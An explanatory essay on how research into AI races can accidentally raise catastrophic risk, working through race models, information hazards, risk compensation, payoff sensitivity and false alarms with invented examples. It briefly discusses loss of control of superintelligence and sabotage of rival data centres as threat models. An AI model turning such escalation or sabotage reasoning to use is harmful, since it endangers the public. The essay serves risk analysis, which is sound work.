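# Accidental harm from research on AI races: how researchers recognise and reduce it

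## What research on AI races is and how it can do harm by accident

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain from building advanced AI first and can go faster by taking less care. Advanced AI here means AI powerful enough to give its owner a large economic or military advantage. Some writers use the phrase only for a contest over military superiority, which others call an AI arms race. The EA Forum's *AI race*, a topic entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, treats an AI race as one case of a winner-take-all technology race, in which the team that finishes first collects all or most of the benefit.

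Some researchers study this competition because they want it to end well or not happen at all. They model, forecast and rehearse it, and propose ways to calm it. Their publications also reach the competitors, and a competitor who learns something new about the race may respond by speeding up.

### Why going first conflicts with taking care

Testing a system, fixing the problems found and delaying a release all take time that a rival can use. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a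 rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much worse a rival's success is for the team than its own.

If two teams with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 both take complete precautions, they score −0.5 and −0.6, so the stronger team wins with no risk of disaster. If the weaker team lowers its precautions to 0.85, it scores −0.45 and wins, but with a 15% risk of disaster. Winning this way is worth 0.85 to it, while letting its rival win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The weaker team therefore does better to stay careful at an enmity of 0.1, when the rival's victory is worth 0.9, and to lower its precautions at an enmity of 0.5, when that victory is worth only 0.5. The stronger team can work this out too, which gives it a reason to lower its own precautions first.

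People close to the technology have described the same pressure without equations. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company says it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that government officials might also accept a risk above 10% of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse to them.

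### Who studies AI races, and how

Strategic research is the study of how AI developers and states behave and should behave. It does not involve building AI systems. Formal models are its most abstract form. An early example is *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Economists and political scientists now build such models too. In June 2026 the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago announced a working paper on speed and safety by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which is also a race model, their paper shows that splitting the industry among more competitors moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

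Academics, non-profit institutes, companies and government bodies forecast when AI capabilities will arrive and measure how far along each developer is. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues of the 1,634 researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference the year before. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

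A scenario describes how events might unfold, and in a war game people act one out. Shahar Avin and his team at Technology Strategy Roleplay run one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, as a workshop for senior figures in government, industry and academia. About 1,000 people have taken part over five years. The software comes from Modeling Cooperation, an independent group of engineers and researchers.

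The same group has also produced a policy proposal, the windfall clause, under which an AI developer promises in advance to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits. Modeling Cooperation argues in a report that such a clause can de-escalate a dangerous competition even when the competitors have incomplete information. In the subtraction model's terms, sharing the prize reduces enmity because it makes a rival's victory less bad. Not everyone expects every version of the idea to have this effect. The EA Forum's entry on windfall clauses lists a March 2023 post titled "A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics".

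Modeling Cooperation puts its yearly costs at roughly $90,000, for one lead engineer and two part-time staff. A very small group can therefore help shape how powerful people picture the competition, which makes the work attractive but also makes its mistakes worrying.

### From a publication to a higher risk

Accidental harm is harm that researchers cause unintentionally when their work changes what readers believe or do. The EA Forum's *Accidental harm* covers all attempts to do good, not just research, but only includes unforeseen effects. That condition is too strict for research, where harm can be foreseen but unintended. For example, an author may foresee that a finding could alarm a developer, publish it because the likely benefit looks larger, and turn out to be wrong.

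The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* that AI policy and strategy, which includes research on AI races, might be the riskiest area it recommends. Its reasons are that people still dispute whether the problem is legitimate, that success is hard to measure, and that a central aim is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict. This is the judgement of experienced advisers, who do not offer a count of actual harms.

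Anyone who claims that a published finding does accidental harm needs to explain who reads it, which beliefs and actions change as a result, and why the risk ends up higher than it would have been otherwise. In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, are building advanced AI, and most observers think Birch is a year behind. An analyst calculates that the gap is only three months. She publishes this estimate, hoping to persuade governments that they have little time left to agree on testing rules.

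| Link | What happens | How the chain could break here |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The analyst posts her estimate online. | She finds an error and withholds it. |
| Reading | Alder's head of strategy reads it. | Only other academics read it. |
| Belief | He concludes that Alder's lead is three months, where he had assumed twelve. | He distrusts the method, or Alder's own staff had already told him the same. |
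| Action | Alder cuts testing before release from twelve weeks to six. | A contract with a large customer fixes the twelve weeks. |
| Higher risk than otherwise | A dangerous flaw reaches users, and the missing weeks of tests would have caught it. | Birch announces a new model days later, which would have made Alder cut the tests anyway. |

The last link contains two claims, and anyone who blames the publication has to defend both. The first is that the shorter testing made things more dangerous, which would be false if the dropped tests were worthless. The second is that the testing was shortened because of the publication. 80,000 Hours illustrates this second claim with a medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and walks on, so the patient gets worse care than if the student had stayed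 away. The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a publication, estimating that effect means asking who else was about to release the same finding, and when.

Every link has to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the estimate is already public and each of the four remaining links has an even chance of holding, given the ones before it. The whole chain then has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of holding. If ten companies each independently had that chance of reacting as Alder did, the chance that at least one would is about 48%. The figures are invented, and companies wouldn't react independently because they watch one another. But the example shows why "this probably won't matter to any given reader" is a weak defence for publishing something to many readers.

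A changed belief can also lead to a better decision. Alder's board might decide that a three-month lead is not worth defending and support the testing rules that the analyst wanted. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a model in which news about capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Anyone who claims that research did harm therefore has to say which way the reader's response changed the risk, not just that the reader responded.

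There is a little experimental evidence on the step from belief to action. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game in which each chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers preregistered the prediction that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but players facing maximums of 60% and 90% chose Unsafe about equally often.

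In analyses that the two researchers present as exploratory, the state of the race did predict behaviour. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. The evidence for an effect of being ahead or behind, from which the paper takes its title, is weaker. The effect was only just statistically significant by the usual threshold in one full version of the regression (p = 0.048) and was not significant in the other (p = 0.113). So the experiment better supports the claim that people respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves than the claim that people panic when they fall behind. The experiment also differs considerably from the Alder case. The players saw their opponent's moves for certain and carried the risk themselves, whereas a company reads an estimate that it may doubt, and a disaster could harm everyone.

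### Information hazards, and what the term leaves out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) provides the best-known vocabulary for harmful knowledge. It defines an information hazard as a risk "that arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information", where the information may itself cause harm or may enable someone to cause it. The paper lists many types of hazard, starting with data hazards, such as a bomb blueprint or the genome of a lethal virus. Strategic research seldom contains such data, but four of the other types fit it better.

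An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. In strategic research, the idea might be that whoever builds advanced AI first could dominate everyone else. An official who heard this could start to think of AI as a prize rather than as one industry among many.

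Discussing an idea can create an attention hazard even if the idea is already known. An adversary has a huge number of possible ways to do damage, and a public discussion that keeps returning to one of them shortens the search. Bostrom therefore rejects the defence that something is already in the public domain. A war-game report that dwells on how easily one side stole the other's AI model might draw a government's attention to theft in this way. Bostrom also warns that trying to suppress an idea can backfire, because secrecy suggests that the idea is valuable.

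A template hazard comes from a pattern that others can copy, such as the way a firm organises itself or the conduct of a bad role model. A scenario that describes a crash national AI programme in detail gives readers a plan for organising one, even if the story ends in catastrophe. A signalling hazard comes from what a communication reveals about whoever makes it. Bostrom's examples are of able scholars who avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, or who use needlessly heavy formalism to show that they are serious. Between states, the signal could do more harm. If a defence ministry pays for a study of how to win an AI race, a rival government may conclude that the ministry means to run one, whatever the study recommends.

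These applications to AI races are illustrations, and no documented cases are given for them here. Bostrom catalogued the harms but declined to estimate how common or serious they are. He allowed that studying a risk could do more harm than good, although he would like to believe that it helps on balance. Critch and Krueger took a similar position about technical AI research. They discussed possible side effects for each of the 29 research directions in their report, which they said was not yet the norm in computer science. They wrote that the document would have been nearly empty if they had included only directions with no possible side effects.

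Bostrom's definition is too narrow for strategic research because it covers only true information. He deliberately leaves out falsehoods because, he says, many of the ways they do harm are obvious. But if the analyst had miscounted and Birch really was a year behind, Alder would still have cut its tests, taking the same risk in response to a threat that did not exist. 80,000 Hours includes academics who publish incorrect findings through bad statistics among its examples of people who do harm by accident.

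Readers can also draw a false conclusion from a true finding. In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform workers at every task within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. Respondents were estimating when the technology would exist, not who would have it, but a hurried reader could take the difference as a sign that Asian laboratories were far ahead.

Wording can also do harm. Two reports can contain the same facts and leave different impressions, which is why some researchers object to the word "race" itself. Bostrom describes a similar problem, the evocation hazard, in which a vivid description provokes reactions that dry prose would not. But his definition covers only true content, and a metaphor or a title can mislead without stating anything true or false.

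In another respect the definition is too wide, because it ignores the author's intent. Someone who publishes a rival's progress to frighten a government into racing creates an information hazard, but the harm is not accidental. Deliberate misuse by a reader is harder to classify. If a saboteur uses a well-meant report to choose a target, the author has contributed by accident to a deliberate act. But most of the readers who matter in an AI race are not saboteurs. Alder's managers, for example, may sincerely believe that the world is safer if they finish before Birch does.

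Accidental harm from research also differs from an accident of an AI system, in which the system fails in use or escapes its operators' control because of how people built, tested or deployed it. In the subtraction model, such an accident is the disaster that happens with probability 1 − *s*. A publication can do accidental harm by lowering *s*, well before any system fails, and that harm is real even if the disaster never happens.

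## Listing the ways a project could make a race worse

A publication can affect a race only through what its readers take from it. One example is news about which competitors are close to each other, and the word "race" may be another. The table gives six more, each with a sign that an author can look for while the project is still easy to change.

| Route to harm | How it makes the race worse | Output most likely to cause it | Sign that a project is exposed |
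|---|---|---|---|
| The prize looks larger | Readers think winning is worth more and accept more risk to win. | A scenario or essay about what advanced AI would do for its owner | The argument fails unless the reader believes the winner gains enormous power. |
| Readers learn which inputs bring progress | A developer moves money to whatever buys the most speed. | A forecast or measurement that divides progress by cause | A developer would pay for the main results. |
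| Risky development looks safer | Developers use the safety they think they have gained to go faster. | A safety assessment, or a proposal for making fast development safe | The summary contains a reassurance that people could quote without its conditions. |
| Readers get a plan for a hostile move | An official finds targets, steps and reasons ready to use. | A war game or strategy paper | The details would help an attacker as much as a defender. |
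| Assumed payoffs pass for proof | Readers conclude that racing is the only rational choice. | A game-theory model | Changing one invented number reverses the conclusion. |
| A false alarm discredits later warnings | Officials stop listening before the real danger arrives. | A forecast with a date in its headline | The authors have no plan for what to say if the date passes quietly. |

### Describing the prize

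In the subtraction model's example, the weaker team lowers its precautions once its enmity *e* passes 0.15. A writer who persuades this team that the winner will rule over the loser raises *e*, even though the technology hasn't changed.

Warnings against racing can also make a race worse. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* to persuade the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking China into a race. To explain why a race might start, they have to say what people hope to win, so they report the belief that the first country to match human abilities with AI could attain global dominance. They add that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". A defence official could read either statement as a reason to hurry.

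The same official would also find reasons to doubt that winning the race would bring global dominance. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. Other writers expect spies to wipe out any lead, and the winner might lose control of what it had built. But some readers stop at the abstract, which mentions global dominance before any of the dangers and leaves out the doubts about whether a lead would last.

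Leaving out the prize would also have a drawback, because an official who thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to negotiate about it. Rendall and colleagues point out that this disbelief may lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control, but may also make them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme. A report that convinces officials that superintelligence is possible could therefore make them both more careful about losing control and more afraid of rival states.

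Stressing the danger doesn't reliably make people want to slow down. In a June 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly because a lead would give it time to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume that China would not launch a preventive war and that the US government would care about a safety regime. Their objections are reasonable, but his essay still shows that someone can take the danger seriously and conclude that his own side should hurry.

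### Showing what speeds up progress

A developer has to divide its budget between chips, staff, data and other inputs, so a study of how much each one contributes could help it go faster. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that splits its computing power, or compute, between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, the speed of capability research is proportional to the compute it gets raised to a power ε. If ε is 0.5, doubling that compute multiplies the speed by about 1.41. If ε were 0.8, doubling it would multiply the speed by about 1.74, and buying chips would be a much better use of money. Gan assumes the value of 0.5 for a scenario, but if a paper measured ε, developers could use the result to decide how much to spend on chips.

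Regulators could also use an estimate of ε. Gan wants to know whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research, and the answer depends partly on how much a cut would delay that research. Halving the compute for capability research slows it by 29% if ε is 0.5 and by 43% if ε is 0.8. The leading developers run their own experiments and may already know roughly what ε is. If so, publishing an estimate would help regulators, but also developers trying to catch up.

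Policy proposals can affect inputs more directly, by recommending that someone pay for them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, presents a model in which a third party changes the price of developers' inputs. Cheaper compute can raise or lower safety, depending on whether additional compute improves safety or performance faster. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitor often helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. Anyone who proposes cheap compute for responsible companies therefore needs to know how much more responsible those companies are than their competitors.

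Even a call for more safety research can speed up a race. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities and that the two are hard to tell apart. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A rule like that would slow capability research less than it appears to if some of the safety work also made AI more capable.

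### Spending a safety advance on speed

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples and says that the extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competition could make the extra risk-taking cancel more of it. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the safety-performance tradeoff model to study this possibility, and Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager to turn the model into an interactive website.

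The website's launch post begins with a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values. They tell every relevant company and government, but several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

In the model, each level of safety limits the performance a developer can reach, and accepting more risk raises that limit. A safety advance makes a system safer at any given level of performance. The developer can keep that benefit, or build a more powerful system and return to a higher risk. Invented figures for Alder, the company whose rival turned out to be only three months behind, show what could happen.

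| Performance of Alder's system | Risk of disaster at first | Risk after a technique that halves it | Risk after a technique that removes nine-tenths of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 80 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 (the most Alder can build) | 20% | 10% | 2% |

Suppose Alder is at a performance of 80, with a 10% risk, and has stopped there because going to 100 would add another 10 percentage points of risk. The technique that halves the risk would bring it down to 5% if Alder changed nothing else. But going to 100 now adds only 5 points, and Alder's rival Birch has the same technique and may make the same move. If Alder goes to 100, it has a better product, but its risk is back at 10% and nobody is safer than before.

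Suppose instead that Alder cares so little about safety that its performance is already at 100. It can't use the technique to raise performance further, so its risk falls from 20% to 10%. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary, the point beyond which higher performance is prohibitively expensive. A large enough advance also lowers the risk from a more careful developer. With the technique that removes nine-tenths of the risk, Alder could go from 80 to 100 and still cut its risk from 10% to 2%.

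The model doesn't account for a safety advance leading researchers to push the boundary outwards. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation if that happens, though probably less than when developers start far from the boundary.

In the model, a safety advance can also raise the total risk, but only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation describes both assumptions as quite restrictive and the result as "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model is therefore a reason to expect less from a safety advance, but not a good reason to keep one secret.

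It is uncertain how strongly real developers would compensate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if risk is low and don't race at all if it is high. This suggests a fall in risk could matter a great deal. But in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, raising an already high risk didn't make players more careful. Companies have more time to calculate than those players did, so they might respond more strongly.

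The model implies that developers who care little about safety gain the most from a safety technique, but they may also be the least willing to use it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the probability of an AI catastrophe), an EA Forum post, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research. Rendall and colleagues are more optimistic about governments. They argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns, and others would probably adopt a solution. How much a developer must give up to use the technique probably matters most. Even a reckless company might protect itself with a technique that required no sacrifice, but it could refuse one that would make it lose the lead.

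Strategic research rarely produces a safety technique, but it can change how safe development looks, which can be worse. Suppose a report convinces Alder that its existing tests halve the risk, when in fact they do nothing. Alder moves from 80 to 100 expecting a 10% risk but takes a 20% one. This can happen without either of the restrictive assumptions, because the supposed safety gain never existed. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments and companies complacent.

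### Publishing a plan for a hostile move

Some strategic research deals with what one state could do to another's AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, is a prominent example. It is the source of Rendall and colleagues' warning about officials who might gamble on losing control. They also cite it in a disagreement about whether a state could stop a rival's AI programme with cyberattacks.

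Several writers have responded to the idea that states could deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out changes that deterrence would require. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded with an essay titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful. They think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed, and although the two leading AI powers could bomb each other's data centres, both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless, though they think a state might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

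Publishing the idea that a threat of sabotage would deter both sides in a race could make everyone safer if the idea is right. But if the threat doesn't deter them, publication could still give each side a reason to hide its data centres or attack first. Criticising a plan can also contribute to the harm, because a critic who explains exactly why an attack would fail also tells the attacker what to fix.

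A crash programme is another kind of hostile move, since a rival may see it as an attempt to dominate. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AI that matches human abilities. This was deliberate advocacy, not accidental harm, but it means that a detailed scenario of such a programme already has readers who might want to carry it out.

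### Mistaking assumed payoffs for proof

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic and military importance.

Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one with less attention to limiting risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner receives *A* and the other country *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the more careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

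A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Its expected gain, before subtracting *c*, is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the gain is smaller than *c*, they are in a coordination game, where neither country has a reason to change on its own, whether both are being careful or both are already accelerating.

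An example with invented payoffs shows how much depends on the assumptions. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| What the two countries do | First country's payoff if *c* = 10 | First country's payoff if *c* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay careful | 70 | 70 |
| Only the first accelerates | 72 | 67 |
| Only the second accelerates | 48 | 43 |
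| Both accelerate | 60 | 55 |

With a cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 2, and the result is a race. With a cost of 15, it loses 3, and the conclusion reverses. The conclusion also reverses if the cost stays at 10 and *x* rises to 0.35, because the gain before subtracting the cost drops to 9.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they assume these quantities rather than estimate them, and they state their main result conditionally. They also list ways the model could be wrong. For example, the two countries might see the risks differently, the country that comes second might benefit from the first one's work, or accidents caused by haste might turn the public against AI. They want to find conditions for cooperation, so it would be unfair to call the report an argument for racing.

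A reader could still take it that way. The title names only the prisoner's dilemma, and the preface says that incentives "will continue to be aligned with accelerated development" until countries design ways to coordinate. The model supports that statement if the real gain from accelerating exceeds the real cost, or if each country expects the other to accelerate anyway. The paper calls the model "mathematically neutral", which is fair in that the algebra works with any payoffs, but someone has to choose the payoffs before the model yields a recommendation.

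The report also has a version with repeated rounds, which shows how a forecast could affect a race. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let *C* be what a country earns in the meantime if both are careful, and *F* what it earns if it alone accelerates. When both countries fix their strategies in advance, staying careful is stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

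With a cost of 10, the bracket is 2. Careful development then has to earn at least 0.22 more per round than accelerating if *p* is 0.9, and at least 2 more if *p* is 0.5. A forecast that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder to sustain. With a cost of 15, the bracket is −3, and the same forecast makes restraint easier because the shared danger is closer too. To predict whether a shorter timeline would push readers toward restraint or away from it, a forecaster needs to know what those readers believe about the prize and the danger.

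### Raising a false alarm

Suppose an official thinks a research group has a 50% chance of being reliable. She expects a reliable group's predictions to come true 80% of the time and an unreliable group's 20% of the time. The group announces that a dangerous capability will appear by December, and it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, her confidence in the group should fall to 20%, and to about 6% after a second failed prediction. She'll probably ignore a third warning, even if it's right. She may also trust other groups less if she doesn't distinguish between them.

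A low-probability warning should do much less damage. If a group put the chance of an event within a year at 10% and its critics put it at 1%, an uneventful year should only lower an observer's confidence in the group from 50% to about 48%. But a headline may leave out the percentage. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. If none has emerged by then, anyone who reported that researchers expected it will seem to have been wrong, even though a researcher who gave it an even chance won't have made a mistake.

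A successful warning can look like a false alarm too. If Alder reads about a dangerous flaw and fixes it, no harm follows, and outsiders may decide the flaw was never serious. Researchers are in a better position if they said beforehand what they expected to happen with and without a fix.

### How researchers have assessed their own agendas

Some researchers have published lists of this kind about their own field. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI can help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), summarises the paper that led to a $15 million foundation for the field. Its paragraph on possible downsides says that groups can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others, and that some of the abilities involved are close to those needed for coercion.

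The resulting Cooperative AI Foundation has since added the subject to its teaching with *Back-fire Risks*, a course unit with a little over three hours of required work. The unit explains how the same ability can serve opposite ends. A party that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. An AI system that understands what others think can cooperate with them or manipulate them. Punishment can uphold a useful norm or force someone to give in. In the final exercise, students spend 45 minutes looking for possible harms in papers from earlier in the course, and for any paper that seems to have none.

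The unit also assigns part of a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, including the section on the downsides of studying failures of cooperation. One concern is that a better understanding of credible commitments could make threats more common and more effective. Another is that people might apply idealised models of rationality naively, as some critics think happened in Cold War strategy. The agenda treats such dangers as a research topic in their own right.

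Most of these concerns are about what AI systems might learn to do. The concern about idealised models is closer to strategic research, because it is about what people do after reading a paper. The lists are useful for finding possible harms, but they don't include estimates of how likely each one is. The course unit's advice is to consider the risks whenever researchers choose a direction or decide whether to publish. An author who follows it would go through the six routes at least twice, since a project with a harmless plan can still produce a report with a dangerous appendix.

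### Checking an invented project

Two researchers at a small institute are drafting a report called *A Treaty Before 2030*. They want the United States and China to limit the compute that anyone may use to train a single AI model. The report opens with a scenario in which one country builds a superintelligence and disables the other's nuclear missiles overnight. It then gives a chart of recent progress, a chapter on enforcement and an appendix with a game-theory model.

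The date in the title could cause a false alarm. The researchers chose 2030 because they think there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by then, but some people will see the title without seeing that figure. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, opponents of the treaty can cite the title as a failed prediction.

The chart divides five years of progress between chips, algorithms and data. The argument for limiting compute depends only on the share that came from chips. Separating algorithms from data adds risk, because a developer would be interested in the full breakdown, and it doesn't strengthen the argument.

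The summary says that models trained below the limit are safe, but the researchers mean that testers have not yet found dangerous abilities in them. A company could quote the summary as a reason to test these models less.

The enforcement chapter names the parts of a data centre that would be easiest to damage if a country broke the treaty. The researchers included these details to show that cheating would have consequences. But negotiators only need to know that a response is possible, and the details would be more useful to a saboteur than to them.

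The appendix uses RAND's model with *A* = 100, *B* = 60, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 15. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 40 = 12, less than the cost of 15, so two careful countries would stay careful and the treaty would hold. These payoffs describe a valuable but limited prize, while the opening scenario describes a much larger one. A reader who believes that scenario might put *A* at 120, which raises the gain to 0.3 × 60 = 18, more than the cost. For that reader, the appendix shows that each country should break the treaty.

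## Using a model to test whether revealing capabilities raises the risk

The treaty report's appendix supported the report's position under one set of payoffs and contradicted it under another. Because results can depend on the inputs in this way, researchers can run a race model on several sets of inputs before publishing and see which ones would make publication dangerous. This check is well suited to findings that would reveal to competitors how capable they all are.

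Armstrong and colleagues found that the teams in their model are safest when none of them knows anything about capabilities, including its own, and called this an example of an information hazard. But their formulas don't support a general rule against telling competitors about one another, because for some inputs a race is safer when every team knows every team's capability than when each knows only its own.

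### What the teams know

In the subtraction model, each of *n* teams draws its capability *c* at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A team can therefore raise its score by at most 1 by dropping its precautions. That is too little to close most gaps in capability if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.5, it lets even the weakest team overtake a leader that takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own.

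Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team is in the same position, so all choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its precautions by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing gains it *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and it now faces an extra risk *d* if it wins, so its expected loss is *d*/*n*. The expected gain, *d* × *se*/μ, equals this loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is above 1, the teams take complete precautions.

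In the next case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win, so it has more to lose from a disaster and takes more care. If there are two teams and each sets its precautions at a fraction *k* of its capability, scores run from 0 to (1 − *k*)μ. Scores are then closer together than capabilities, so a small cut in precautions is more likely to move a team ahead of its rival. For a team of capability *c*, the expected gain from a cut of *d* is *d* × *kce*/((1 − *k*)μ) and the expected loss is *d* × *c*/μ. The two are equal when *k* = 1/(1 + *e*).

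If the teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team only has to discourage the runner-up, whose capability is lower by Δ. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the runner-up can win only by taking precautions below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up has no reason to compete once the leader has lowered *s* to Δ/*e*, so the leader stops there. For example, if two teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader cuts its precautions to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. It wins, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but with an 80% risk of disaster.

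Averaging the winner's risk over all the capabilities that two teams might draw gives these formulas.

| What the two teams know | Winner's precautions (at most 1) | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(2*e*) | 1 − μ/(2*e*), or 0 if μ is at least 2*e* |
| Their own capability | *c*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)) if μ is below 1 + *e*, otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) |
| Both capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(3*e*) if μ is below *e*, otherwise *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) |

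### Two cases with opposite answers

Suppose enmity is 1, meaning each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and μ is 2. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, they take complete precautions and the risk is 0%. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 33%. If both know each other's capability as well, the risk is 1/2 − 1/12, or 42%. Based on these numbers, an adviser would tell researchers not to reveal their capabilities.

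With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 50% under ignorance, 78% under private knowledge and 67% under full disclosure. Ignorance is still safest, but full disclosure is now safer than private knowledge. Since the second case changes both inputs, it helps to change them one at a time to see the effect of each.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
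|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Neither change reverses the ranking. With μ at 2, disclosure is safer only if enmity falls below about 0.29. With enmity at 1, lowering μ produces only a tie.

The reason is how the leader's precautions change when the teams learn each other's capabilities, from *c*/(1 + *e*) to Δ/*e*. Unless the leader was already taking complete precautions, disclosure makes it more careful when the runner-up's capability is less than 1/(1 + *e*) of its own. That means less than half at an enmity of 1, and less than two thirds at 0.5. The runner-up's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the leader's, so disclosure makes the leader more careful in half of all races at the higher enmity and two thirds at the lower one.

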